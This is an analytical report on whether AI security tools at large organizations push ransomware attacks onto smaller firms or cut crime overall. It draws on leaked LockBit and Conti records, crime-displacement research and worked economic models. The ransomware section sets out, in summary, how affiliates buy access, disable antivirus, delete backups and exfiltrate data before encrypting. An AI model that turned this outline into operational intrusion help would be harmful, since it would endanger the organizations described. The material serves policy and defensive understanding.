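# Do AI defenses at large organizations push cyberattacks onto weaker victims?

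## How ransomware crime works and what it means for crime to move

Large organizations are adopting AI systems that find flaws in software, watch networks for intruders and repair weak points faster than people can. When these systems stop an attack, the criminals may go after a smaller firm or a less protected country, or they may commit less crime. Researchers have not yet measured which of these happens with AI defenses, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of other crimes, data on ransomware victims and how insurers treat applicants with weak security.

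The cybercrime most at issue is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organization's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Until about 2017 criminals mostly used it to lock single computers. In 2018 they began turning to the networks of large organizations, which could pay far bigger ransoms, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. Investigators call this "big game hunting". Attackers have therefore already moved once toward larger victims for more money, and better defenses at those organizations might push them back toward smaller ones.

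### Who does what in a ransomware attack

Most ransomware criminals split the work. In the most common arrangement, ransomware as a service, a core group writes the encrypting software and runs a website where its customers, called affiliates, can generate a fresh copy for each victim, negotiate by chat and publish stolen files. The affiliates break into the victim's network and carry out the attack, and the two sides split any ransom. The UK's NCSC and NCA wrote in 2023 that the core group's share had until recently been about 45%, but that competition was already driving it down. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), Europol's assessment of internet crime, reports that Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, gives its affiliates 80 to 85%. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), which traced ransom payments through public records of cryptocurrency transfers, found that affiliates tend to get a larger share of larger ransoms,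 which gives them another reason to prefer rich victims.

Affiliates vary a great deal in skill. In May 2025 someone broke into the management panel of LockBit, for years one of the largest of these services, and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the data, which cover about four months and list 75 users, 62 of them tagged "newbie" and only five "verified". Many of the 208 negotiation chats contain no message from the victim. Closed groups such as Cl0p are at the other end of the range. They write their own malware, carry out their own attacks and sometimes exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Beginners and experts may well react differently to a hardened bank. Beginners lose little because they were unlikely to get in anyway, while experts lose a real prospect and have the skill to look for another way in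 or another victim.

Many affiliates buy access to a network from an initial access broker. Brokers acquire stolen passwords in bulk or scan the internet for machines with known flaws. They test which logins work, estimate how many computers are on each network, identify the company, and look up its value in business registers and commercial databases. They then sell the access, often for thousands of dollars, at a price that depends on the company's value.

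Most criminals, according to the NCSC and NCA, gather access wherever they can get it and then choose which victims are worth extorting, rather than setting out to attack a particular company. An attack can therefore "move" when an affiliate who loses access to a big manufacturer turns to the next victim on an existing list. Attacks could shift toward weaker victims this way without any criminal looking for them. However, the small firm further down the list may have been attacked anyway.

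Castaño and colleagues reconstruct the fairly fixed routine that LockBit's affiliates follow once inside a network. The intruder installs tools that survive a restart, steals passwords that give more access, switches off the antivirus software and deletes local backup copies. The intruder then maps the network, spreads across it and copies out selected files before encrypting what is left and leaving a ransom note.

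That sequence gives the criminals two ways to pressure the victim. Encryption stops the organization from working, and the criminals can threaten to publish the copied files even if the victim restores everything from backups. Security researchers call this double extortion. Some groups choose their method to suit the victim. The NCSC and NCA describe groups encrypting the data of logistics companies, which cannot run without it, and only stealing data from healthcare services, where patient privacy is the top priority.

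To make the threat credible, groups run leak sites, where they name victims and release their files. These sites supply much of the public data on ransomware, but the data are skewed because victims who pay generally do not appear and some groups have no site. Surveys are also incomplete, because they include only attacks that organizations notice and choose to report. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 1% of businesses reported ransomware in the previous 12 months, down from 3% a year earlier. Europol, which covers a wider area and uses different methods, saw ransomware attacks rise steadily through 2025.

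### What AI hardening consists of

Hardening is any measure that makes a target more difficult or less rewarding to attack. Criminologists apply the idea to fences, gates and locks. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) applies it to passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, intrusion detection and security staff. AI systems speed up much of this work. They can check an organization's code and settings for flaws before an attacker finds them. They can also compare logins, messages and network traffic with normal behavior and cut off anything suspicious, ideally before the intruder reaches the backups. AI systems can write and test software fixes too. Fixing flaws quickly is important because criminals study newly released fixes to learn what was broken. NCSC and NCA report that in most cases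 attack code is widely available on criminal forums within a week.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of surveyed organizations had adopted AI for security, mainly to detect phishing (deceptive messages that trick staff into giving up passwords or money), respond to intrusions and analyze user behavior. Small firms, governments and nongovernmental organizations lagged behind larger companies in adopting these tools. Ordinary precautions also vary with size. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 76% of large British businesses have a formal plan for responding to a cyber incident, compared with 21% of the smallest.

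### The kinds of displacement

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a police guide funded by the US Justice Department, describes displacement as a shift in crime caused by a preventive measure. Offenders may pick another place, time or target, change their methods, or take up a different kind of crime. A rise in attacks on small firms is therefore displacement only if stronger defenses elsewhere caused it. A review summary by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, adds a sixth kind of displacement, a change of offender. The examples below are illustrations, except for the change of method, which Europol has observed.

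| What changes | Example from cybercrime |
|---|---|
| Place | Firms in one country harden, and a group turns to similar firms in another country. |
| Time | Monitoring stops intruders during working hours, and they strike on a holiday weekend. |
| Target | An affiliate loses access to a large insurer and extorts a dental practice. |
| Method | Firms learn to recover encrypted files, and criminals threaten to publish stolen ones. |
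| Offense | Extortion stops paying, and a ransomware group takes up payment fraud. |
| Offender | Outsiders can no longer break in, and an employee starts selling the company's data. |

The shift to leak threats shows that a defense can work as intended and still leave the victim exposed. Backups let companies restore lost data, but they can't stop criminals from publishing it. Europol links the shift to companies now coping better with losing data than with seeing it published.

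Guerette defines displacement as the changes offenders make so that they can keep offending, and calls it replacement when new offenders take over. The distinction is hard to apply to ransomware because names change so quickly. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and found noticeable overlap among the people behind them. A new name on a leak site may belong to a newcomer or to a group that the police thought they had shut down.

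The kinds of displacement that matter for AI hardening are a change of target, from large organizations to small ones, and a change of place, from well-defended countries to others. One attack can involve both, as when a group gives up on a German carmaker and extorts a clinic in Peru, and it should be counted only once. Researchers know far less about shifts between targets than about shifts between locations, as CREST notes, and the locations they have studied are mostly near one another. Physical distance matters little on a network. A burglar who moves has to learn new streets, but an attacker can reach a server in Lima as easily as one in Munich, even if language, wealth and the risk of arrest differ. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), points out that organized groups such as human traffickers have the money, knowledge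 and contacts to shift their crimes to another region or country, while occasional thieves do not. Ransomware groups look more like the traffickers in this respect.

### Diffusion of benefits

A preventive measure can also reduce crime where nobody applied it. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd (1994) proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this opposite of displacement and traced the effect to two processes.

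In deterrence, offenders think the risk of getting caught extends further than it does. A bus operator in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the children responsible could not tell which buses had cameras.

Discouragement happens when the reward no longer seems worth the effort to offenders, even if their risk of arrest has not changed. On one British housing estate, burglars targeted the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled. Burglars could then no longer count on finding coins in any given home, and the risk of burglary dropped across the estate as a whole.

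Discouragement seems to fit ransomware better. Many of the criminals live in countries that will not cooperate with foreign police, so a failed intrusion seldom leads to an arrest. But hardening might lower the average value of a batch of stolen logins until some brokers and affiliates find that sorting through it is no longer profitable.

### Counting the net effect

To judge hardening by its whole effect, one has to combine what it prevents, what it displaces and what it prevents elsewhere:

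**net crime prevented = attacks prevented at hardened targets − attacks displaced + attacks prevented elsewhere by diffusion**

In Guerette's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in the area it covers and displacement adds 50 in a comparison area, so the net reduction is 50. If the measure also discourages 10 crimes in the comparison area, the net reduction becomes 60. Someone who watches only the comparison area will then see a rise of 40, and cannot tell whether 50 crimes were displaced and 10 discouraged, or 40 were displaced and none discouraged.

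Each term compares what happened with what would have happened without the hardening, not with the previous year's figure. Suppose attacks on small firms rise from 500 to 700 in the year when large firms install AI defenses. If cheaper attack tools would have raised the number to 660 anyway, the hardening added 40 attacks, not 200. Researchers can't observe the 660, so they have to estimate it from comparable firms that the hardening did not affect. Such firms are hard to find when the same criminals can reach firms everywhere.

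The share of crime that moves can also depend on whether it is measured in attacks or in losses. Suppose hardening prevents 100 attacks on large organizations that would have cost $1 million each, and 40 attacks costing $100,000 each hit small firms instead. Then 40% of the attacks have moved, but only 4% of the losses ($4 million of $100 million). The net reduction is 60 attacks and $96 million in losses.

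A small firm can be hurt more by an attack than a large company that loses more money. For a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million attack costs 0.05% of revenue. For a firm with $1 million in revenue, a $100,000 attack costs 10% and may close the business. Guerette calls displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and malign when it makes matters worse, for instance by falling on more vulnerable groups. A shift from large organizations to small ones can fit both descriptions if it reduces total losses but moves them to victims who are less able to bear them.

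People who disagree about the effects of AI defenses at large organizations mostly hold one of three views. The displacement view is that hardening these organizations mainly moves attacks to weaker victims. The diffusion view is that it lowers crime overall and partly protects organizations that did not harden. The expansion view is that weaker victims suffer more attacks whether or not large organizations harden, because AI makes attacks cheaper.

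## The case that attacks move to weaker victims

The argument for displacement has five premises. Attackers want income and care little which victim provides it. They can tell hard targets from soft ones. The skills they use against large organizations also work against small ones. Soft targets are plentiful and still worth attacking. Attackers keep working at full capacity after their old targets harden. If all five hold, the same criminals will attack weaker victims when large organizations are protected.

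### How well the premises hold up

Leaked records support the claim about income. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher published the internal chat logs of Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read the logs alongside public Bitcoin records and found that Conti ran much like an ordinary company, with managers, recruiters, a payroll and expense claims. They traced $77.9 million in confirmed and likely ransoms, and $31.2 million in salaries and other expenses. Conti had a policy against attacking healthcare, yet it attacked Ireland's public health service. The premise fits spies much less well, since a government that wants one ministry's files gains nothing by attacking a weaker victim instead, so the displacement view is about criminals who attack for money.

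It is less clear that attackers can tell hard targets from soft ones. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991), an economic model of burglary, contrasts iron bars on a window, which a thief can see from the street, with a safe, which the thief discovers only once inside. AI systems that monitor a network from within are probably more like the safe. But attackers may not need to know how well each firm is defended. Shavell's thieves know from long experience how well households generally protect themselves, even when they can't see the precautions inside a particular house. An affiliate who has failed at several large companies could likewise conclude that large companies have become harder to attack, and pick smaller ones from a business register.

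The skills do seem to transfer. LockBit's affiliates followed much the same routine from one network to the next, and Conti's members had already moved between criminal businesses. After a 2015 takedown ended Dyre, a program for stealing bank logins, the remaining members of the group behind it moved to a successor called Trickbot. Trickbot later provided access to victims' networks for two brands of ransomware, first Ryuk and then Conti. Gray and colleagues found about 18% of the leaked Trickbot aliases on Conti's chat server. One Conti member described a specialized team that attacked only defense and military companies, but the group also advertised for programmers, system administrators and data analysts, whose skills are useful against a network of any size.

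Recent writers on AI security have mostly addressed how many easy targets there are. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) observe that many firms have spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. AI could widen the gap between these firms and the best-protected ones. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI defenses by 2027. It expected a "digital divide" that would leave a large proportion of systems more vulnerable.

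Access to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is very good at finding software flaws, has so far followed this pattern. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that only about 50 organizations could use it in the first two months, and about 200 after that, most of them multinationals. Surnow expects attacks on rich targets to spread abroad, while small firms may suffer most within the United States. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, add that many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff and money to turn model access into working protection, and that security vendors have little incentive to build products for them.

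The gap in protection between large and small organizations may be narrower than their access to the top models suggests. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), high usage fees and shifting restrictions make it nearly impossible for small and medium firms to use the most advanced American models consistently, but a range of other AI security tools already rival those models. Unequal protection also doesn't show that attacks move to weaker victims. Ee and Kraprayoon expect trouble for weak organizations because AI makes attacks cheaper, and that trouble could come even if no large company improved its defenses.

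Conti's payroll is some evidence that attackers would keep working if large victims became too difficult. One manager reported a monthly wage bill of $146,294 for about 80 people. A group that owes salaries every month has a reason to move its staff to smaller victims. Affiliates, who work for a share of the ransom, are under less pressure and can stop more easily.

In 2009, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore built a formal model of a similar process, which they called the iterated weakest link. A defender protects a system with several possible points of attack and is unsure which is weakest. The attacker uses the cheapest one. The defender closes it, and the attacker turns to the next cheapest, until every remaining one would cost more to attack than the attacker would gain. Böhme and Moore used the model to explain why a defender may reasonably wait to see where attacks come before spending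 money.

All the links in their model belong to one defender, who pays for every fix and suffers every loss. The displacement view applies the same logic to a whole economy, with each organization as a link. A company that has closed one hole in its own network has good reason to look for the next, but much less reason to pay for the security of a clinic that the attackers try instead.

### A worked example

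The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose attackers can make 100 attempts a month and 100 large firms are within reach. An attempt on a large firm costs $10,000, succeeds 10% of the time and then yields $400,000. On average it earns

**0.10 × $400,000 − $10,000 = $30,000**

An attempt on a small firm costs $4,000, succeeds 20% of the time and yields $60,000, so it earns

**0.20 × $60,000 − $4,000 = $8,000**

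The attackers spend all 100 attempts on large firms, succeed in 10 and make $3.0 million a month. Small firms are already easier to break into, but attackers leave them alone because they pay less. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, likewise describes attackers as looking for the best combination of vulnerability and value, which is not always the weakest target.

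Now AI hardening cuts the success rate against large firms to 2%. Attackers lose an average of $2,000 on each attempt against a large firm, so they move all 100 attempts to small firms, where 20 succeed. The number of victims rises from 10 large firms a month to 20 small ones, even though criminal profit falls from $3.0 million to $0.8 million and total ransom payments fall from $4.0 million to $1.2 million.

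Weaker hardening would have had a different effect:

| Success rate against large firms | Average profit per attempt on a large firm | Victims per month | Criminal profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,000 | 10 large | $3.0 million |
| 5% | $10,000 | 5 large | $1.0 million |
| 2% | −$2,000 | 20 small | $0.8 million |

At a 5% success rate, an attempt on a large firm still earns more than one on a small firm, so no attacks move and the number of victims halves. Attackers switch once the rate drops below 4.5%, because an attempt on a large firm then earns less than the $8,000 available from a small one. Attacking large firms would still be profitable at that point, and would lose money only below 2.5%, which is the $10,000 cost divided by the $400,000 reward.

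Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, derive a similar cutoff for an attacker who can try the same target repeatedly. If *c* is the cost of an attempt and *G* the gain from a break-in, a rational attacker makes no attempt when the chance of success is at or below

**1 − e^(−c/G)**

With the example's figures, the cutoff is about 2.47% for large firms and 6.4% for small ones. Ebel and Mitra's model has only one defender, so it can show when an attacker gives up on a target but not where the attacker goes next. When the attackers in the example can switch to small firms, they leave large firms sooner than the 2.47% cutoff implies.

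The result also depends on the attackers having been short of time. An attempt on a small firm earned $8,000 before any firm hardened, so attackers with spare time would already have been attacking small firms as well as large ones, and hardening at the large firms would not have changed that. If AI lets criminals make many more attempts with the same staff, they are less likely to be short of time, and a rise in attacks on small firms is less likely to be displacement.

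### Why a firm can buy too much protection

The large firms in the example have no reason to count what happens to the small ones. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's decision that falls on others and that the party does not count. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed how one victim's incentive to prevent crime can differ from the incentive of victims as a group. Shavell later worked this out in more detail, with three effects of precautions:

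- **Diversion:** a household that adds visible precautions sends the thief to another house. Its value is the drop in that household's chance of a break-in, multiplied by what a thief would take.
- **Deterrence:** when every household adds precautions, theft pays less and thieves do less of it. Its value is the drop in everyone's chance of a break-in, again multiplied by what a thief would take.
- **Theft reduction:** a thief who does get in leaves with less.

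A household deciding alone counts diversion and theft reduction but ignores deterrence, because one house barely changes what thieves can expect to earn. Households deciding together would still count theft reduction, but they would count deterrence instead of diversion, because the neighbors would have bars on their windows too. People acting alone therefore buy too much visible protection when diversion is larger than deterrence, and too little when it is smaller. Collett-Schmitt's *Alarming Behavior* applies this reasoning to home burglar alarms advertised with a sign or sticker, which lower the owner's risk of burglary and raise the risk for neighbors without one.

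Hidden protection doesn't divert criminals to other victims, so a household acting alone buys less of it than victims would want as a group. Ayres and Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that buyers of Lojack, a concealed tracker for stolen cars, received less than 10% of its total benefit to society.

In the worked example, each large firm initially expects to lose $40,000 a month in ransoms (10% of $400,000). Suppose only one firm hardens, and the attackers redirect their attempt on it to one of the other 99. The expected loss of $40,000 a month moves from the hardened firm to the others, so victims as a group are worse off by whatever the firm spent on hardening.

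If all 100 large firms harden, they save a total of $4.0 million a month and small firms lose $1.2 million. Per hardened firm, that is a saving of $40,000 and a loss of $12,000, so victims as a group gain $28,000 before paying for the protection. If protection costs each large firm $35,000 a month, the firm comes out $5,000 ahead and buys it, but victims as a group are $7,000 worse off. If it costs $10,000, the group is $18,000 better off, although the small firms are still worse off than before. Hardening can therefore be worthwhile even when it displaces attacks, but the large firm's own savings overstate the benefit.

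Bono expects AI to produce the same distortion. Companies would spend too much on private defenses that redirect attackers, and too little on sharing warning signs of attacks, which would help everyone. This is a conjecture, since Bono did not derive it from a full model with several defenders.

Other models suggest that overspending is most likely when organizations are loosely connected. In de Witte, Frasca and colleagues' *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019), organizations hold some of each other's confidential data, so a break-in at one also harms its partners. If attackers target the least protected organization and the organizations share little data, the others spend more than is best for the group. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), one organization's security pushes attackers toward others but also makes an intrusion less likely to spread to them. When the connections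 are weak, dividing control among more independent defenders tends to increase overspending. A bank that improves its security may therefore do little for an unrelated dental practice, while its own suppliers could benefit.

Protection that only moves crime to other victims is not necessarily wasteful. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that people whom a crime would hurt more tend to take more precautions, so crime shifts toward people it hurts less and society may gain. The example fits this argument in dollars, since each successful attack costs a large firm $400,000 and a small one $60,000. It may not fit when losses are measured relative to the size of the firm, and Surnow warns that attacks could bankrupt small companies.

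Shavell's way of counting social costs also fits ransomware poorly. It treats stolen property as a transfer from victim to thief, so it counts only the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort. But a ransomware attack can shut down a factory or a hospital, and nobody gains what is lost during the shutdown. The $1.2 million that small firms pay in the example therefore understates what displacement costs them, and the $4.0 million understates what large firms save.

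### Whether attackers would accept the lower profit

The weakest premise is that attackers stay in business when their profit falls from $3.0 million to $0.8 million. The worked example assumes that they still make 100 attempts a month. In Shavell's model they would make fewer, because thieves add effort only as long as the extra effort is profitable, so they put in less when there is less to steal.

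Conti's records give mixed evidence on whether attackers would quit if ransomware became less lucrative. The group's members carried on after losing Dyre and after later name changes, which suggests that they do not give up easily. But ransomware was becoming more lucrative at the time, so their persistence reveals little about what they would do if profits fell. Many of the staff could probably have left. The manager's main team of 52 people cost $97,447 a month, or about $1,900 each, and Conti recruited some of its workers through ordinary job sites without telling them what the business was. People with those skills might find legal work at similar pay. The leaders had more to lose by quitting, as one manager's known Bitcoin addresses had received about $1.2 million.

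The number of victims can rise even if some attackers give up. In the example, attacks on small firms succeed 20% of the time, so 50 attempts a month produce 10 victims, the same number as before the hardening. The total rises only if attackers make more than half as many attempts as before.

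## The case that strong defenses reduce crime overall

Criminals attack large organizations because that pays best. When stronger defenses block those attacks, any substitute attack pays less, and some attackers may decide none is worth the trouble. How many quit depends on what they could earn from the same time and skill by doing something else, legal or not.

In the earlier worked example, hardening sent 100 attempts a month from large firms to small ones, because attackers could still earn $8,000 per attempt there. Suppose instead that they could earn $10,000 elsewhere in the time an attempt takes. Before the hardening, they still attack large firms, where an attempt earns $30,000. Afterward, an attempt would lose $2,000 on a large firm and earn only $8,000 on a small one, so they stop attacking. The number of victims falls from 10 a month to none, and no attacks move to small firms.

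In practice, some attackers will have better alternatives than others. If 60 of the 100 attempts come from people who could earn $10,000 elsewhere and 40 from people who could earn only $3,000, then 40 attempts move to small firms and produce 8 victims, where there were none before. Total ransom payments still fall from $4.0 million to $480,000. The gain is also smaller if the better-paid alternative is another crime, such as payment fraud.

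Clarke and Weisburd apply the same reasoning to ordinary crime. They expect displacement only where other crimes offer roughly the same benefits without much more risk or effort. When Germany made motorcyclists wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell without a substantial shift to car or bicycle theft. Bicycles and cars lack the thrill of a motorcycle, and cars may also be harder to steal.

Ransomware criminals have closer substitutes, since a small firm's network resembles a large one much more than a bicycle resembles a motorcycle. According to *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of the research, offenders are most likely to switch when the other targets are familiar or share the features that drew them to the original crime. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, called these features "choice-structuring properties".

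### When attackers cannot tell firms apart

Outside options can limit displacement, but in the example they never make small firms safer than before. Small firms can become safer if attackers cannot tell which firms are well defended. In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams model attackers who choose targets at random and take part only if the expected reward covers their costs, including the profit they could have made elsewhere. Better defenses at one firm lower the average reward, so fewer attackers take part and every firm faces fewer attacks.

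Suppose the attackers in the worked example cannot tell large firms from small ones and make half their attempts on each. An average attempt earns $19,000 before the large firms harden their defenses and $3,000 afterward. If the attackers could earn $10,000 elsewhere, they stop, which spares the 10 small firms they would have broken into each month. If they could earn only $2,000 elsewhere, they keep attacking, and small firms are no better or worse off.

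Pym and colleagues conclude that firms acting on their own spend too little on security, because each ignores the benefit to the others. In models where protection diverts criminals to other firms, firms can instead spend too much. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about what attackers know, since defenses cannot divert an attacker who chooses targets at random. Ransomware criminals do not choose entirely at random, because access brokers look up a company's value before selling a way into its network.

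The model also shows how strong defenses may need to be. In the numerical example that Pym and colleagues give, only the first attacker to break into a firm gets the reward, and each attempt costs 1% of that reward. More attackers join until the average profit is zero. If *a* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* is the number of attempts per firm, this happens when

**(1 − (1 − a)^n) / n = 0.01**

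Solving the equation for different success rates gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts per firm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 99 |
| 2% | 80 |
| 1.5% | 59 |
| 1% | 1 |

Cutting the success rate from 10% to 5% barely changes the number of attempts, because at either rate so many attackers compete for each firm that one of them is almost certain to get in. Cutting the rate from 2% to 1% drives nearly all of them away. If real attackers behave like this, modest improvements in security would do little to reduce crime, while very strong defenses could reduce it a great deal.

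### Deterrence and discouragement

Clarke and Weisburd's two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement, could also protect firms that did not harden their defenses. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far protection reaches. Clarke and Weisburd give the example of Caller ID. After phone companies in parts of New Jersey introduced it, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1 to 2% of customers had the device. Callers usually could not know who had it. Similarly, an intruder who hears that companies now use AI to watch their networks might stay away from a firm that has no such system.

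But deterrence usually depends on a real chance of getting caught. When a British university put cameras in its parking lots, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 the year before to 65 the year after, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. They fell just as much in the one lot the cameras did not cover. Clarke and Weisburd add that guards using the cameras made three arrests as soon as the system was running and three more in the next three months. Ransomware criminals have much less reason to worry because they are seldom arrested.

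Offenders may also discover that the risk is smaller than they thought, as happened with some crackdowns on drunk driving. Cybercriminals could discover this quickly, because they can use software to test many networks from a safe distance.

Stronger defenses can discourage criminals even without arrests. In the late 1980s Australian banks made themselves much harder to rob, and robberies then fell at all kinds of commercial targets, including convenience stores, gas stations and betting shops. The researchers who studied the change suggested that many robbers had come to feel that robbery in general was no longer worthwhile, though they inferred this from the crime figures. The diffusion view predicts a similar effect from AI hardening, in which stronger defenses at large organizations also reduce attacks on small firms.

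Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, describe an online equivalent in which everyone chooses strong passwords except one person, who uses "abcdefg" for everything. Guessing common passwords would no longer be profitable, so criminals would stop doing it, and that person would be safe despite the weak password.

A person with a bad password is safe only because attackers cannot identify them. Attackers can easily tell a dental practice from a bank, so small organizations may not get the same protection. Clarke and Weisburd also describe offenders who are discouraged because they overestimate how much the rewards have fallen, but a ransomware group that keeps accounts, as Conti did, would soon notice if small firms were still paying.

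### Why mass attacks must pay on average

Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most people online come to so little harm. About two billion people used the internet when they wrote, and most ignored most security advice. Yet Florêncio and Herley cite estimates that criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users each year. If attackers always found and used each person's weakest point, that share should have been far higher.

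One explanation is that criminals who attack huge numbers of people pay for failed attacks as well as successful ones. Their profit therefore depends on the combined defensive effort of everyone they attack, and an attack that works on some people can still lose money overall.

Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do so, and software can find the dog's name online for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account per million people. If that account holds $100 and 100 attackers have had the same idea, each can expect $1 for researching a million people.

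Hardening adds to this collective defense only when it protects organizations that criminals would otherwise have broken into. If ransomware affiliates already had no chance against a particular bank, better AI monitoring there would not make attacks less profitable.

Florêncio and Herley considered mass attacks on consumers and left out criminals who study a particular victim. Ransomware combines both approaches, since brokers collect stolen logins in bulk and affiliates then work through each network by hand. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that criminals who put effort into each victim need victims who are visibly worth much more than average, and that such victims are rare. By this reasoning, an expert group that can no longer attack large companies would find few good replacements, and much of its work on small firms would be unprofitable.

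### What happens when viable victims become rarer

If hardening makes good victims harder to find, criminal profits can fall faster than the number of good victims. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a person viable if an attack on them would make money. Attackers cannot see who is viable, but they can make a guess from clues such as where someone lives or works. Their expected profit is

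**(d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C) × N**

Here *N* is the number of people in the population and *d* is the share who are viable. The attacker attacks a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of the others. *G* is the net gain from a viable person and *C* is the cost of a failed attack.

Herley works through a case in which *G* is nine times *C*, and the attacker's clues rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. To put this in dollars, suppose an attempt costs $100 (*C*) and a viable person pays $1,000, for a net gain of $900 (*G*). The population is 10,000, and the viable share falls from 10% to 1%.

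| | 10% viable | 1% viable | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 1,000 | 100 | 10-fold |
| People attacked | 2,456 | 163 | 15-fold |
| Victims | 818 | 34 | 24-fold |
| Profit | $572,400 | $17,730 | 32-fold |

When the share of viable people falls from 10% to 1%, the attacker has a tenth as many viable targets and must also be more selective. With these figures, an attack is worthwhile only if the person has more than a 10% chance of being viable. Anyone who looks even slightly promising qualifies when 10% of the population is viable, but at 1%, a person's clues must be at least 11 times as common among viable people as among the rest. The attacker therefore goes after 34% of the viable people instead of 82%. An attacker who kept the old standard would approach about 1,800 people who pay nothing, and would lose about $107,000.

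Attackers may also get worse at guessing who is a good victim, because learning to recognize one takes many examples. In Herley's model, the least protected people can escape attack if there are too few of them to make the search profitable.

Hardening large firms protects small ones in this way only if attackers search for victims in both groups at once. If attackers can list small firms separately, the share of viable targets on that list stays the same however well the banks defend themselves. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives small American businesses as an example of a group that would need extra protection if criminals were clearly making money from it.

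Florêncio and Herley give another case in which attackers can tell which targets are easy. Researchers had found a way to use European payment cards without knowing the PIN. Criminals had little need for it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection.

### Why attackers might carry on anyway

The $10,000 outside option in the first example may be too high. Suppose members of Conti's main team could earn their average pay of about $1,900 a month in a legal job, and one person can carry out an attempt on a small firm in a month. The attempt earns $8,000 after expenses, more than four times the legal wage. Crime would pay less than the job only if each attempt took more than four person-months of work. Where legal pay is lower or people with these skills cannot find work, even a much less profitable attack could be worth making.

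A criminal group may also keep going because of money it has already spent. The Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams paper mentions six Estonians whom the FBI accused of making about $14 million from four million infected computers. The fraud required a large investment in legitimate web businesses as a front. Criminals cannot get such money back by quitting, so they have reason to continue as long as each new attack covers its own costs and pays better than their alternatives.

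New groups have to recover setup costs that existing groups have already paid. Suppose attackers earn $8,000 per attempt against small firms and could earn $6,000 elsewhere. An existing group keeps attacking small firms. A new group that must spend $500,000 on setup and expects to make 200 attempts needs another $2,500 from each, or at least $8,500 per attempt, so it never forms. Hardening could then displace attacks at first and reduce crime later, as old groups break up and nobody replaces them. The delay would be shorter for affiliates, who can rent their software and have less invested.

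Herley also points out that attackers with little money may go broke before an attack succeeds. In the worked example, hardening cuts the success rate against large firms from 10% to 2%, which raises the chance of 20 failures in a row from 12% to 67%. Those 20 attempts would cost $200,000. Some affiliates might quit, but others might turn to small firms, where the chance of 20 straight failures is only about 1%. The risk of a long run of failures could even push affiliates toward small firms while large ones still pay more on average.

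Herley's result also depends on attempts costing something. If they were free, attackers would approach all 10,000 people in the example, all 100 remaining viable people would become victims instead of 34, and profit would fall only tenfold. Spam is nearly free. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that no attack is completely free, because criminals have to set up their equipment and turn stolen access into money, and it describes cost as "the principal brake on attacker effort". Ransomware affiliates incur costs when they buy access, work through a network and negotiate. If AI took over enough of that work to cut the cost of an attempt from $100 to $10, the number of victims in Herley's example would rise from 34 to 82.

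## The case that cheap attacks grow everywhere

On the expansion view, cheap AI attacks threaten weaker victims whatever large organizations do. Murphy and Stone made a detailed case for this in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025).

They call the likely victims trailing-edge organizations, meaning those that have old software and few security staff and are slow to fix flaws. Large organizations can be trailing-edge too. Equifax, an American credit bureau with a security department and regular audits, learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff installed the fix within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed until July 30 and took records on about 148 million Americans.

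### Why weak firms used to escape

Basic security is poor at many companies. According to British government figures cited by Murphy and Stone, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Most of these firms still escaped serious attacks.

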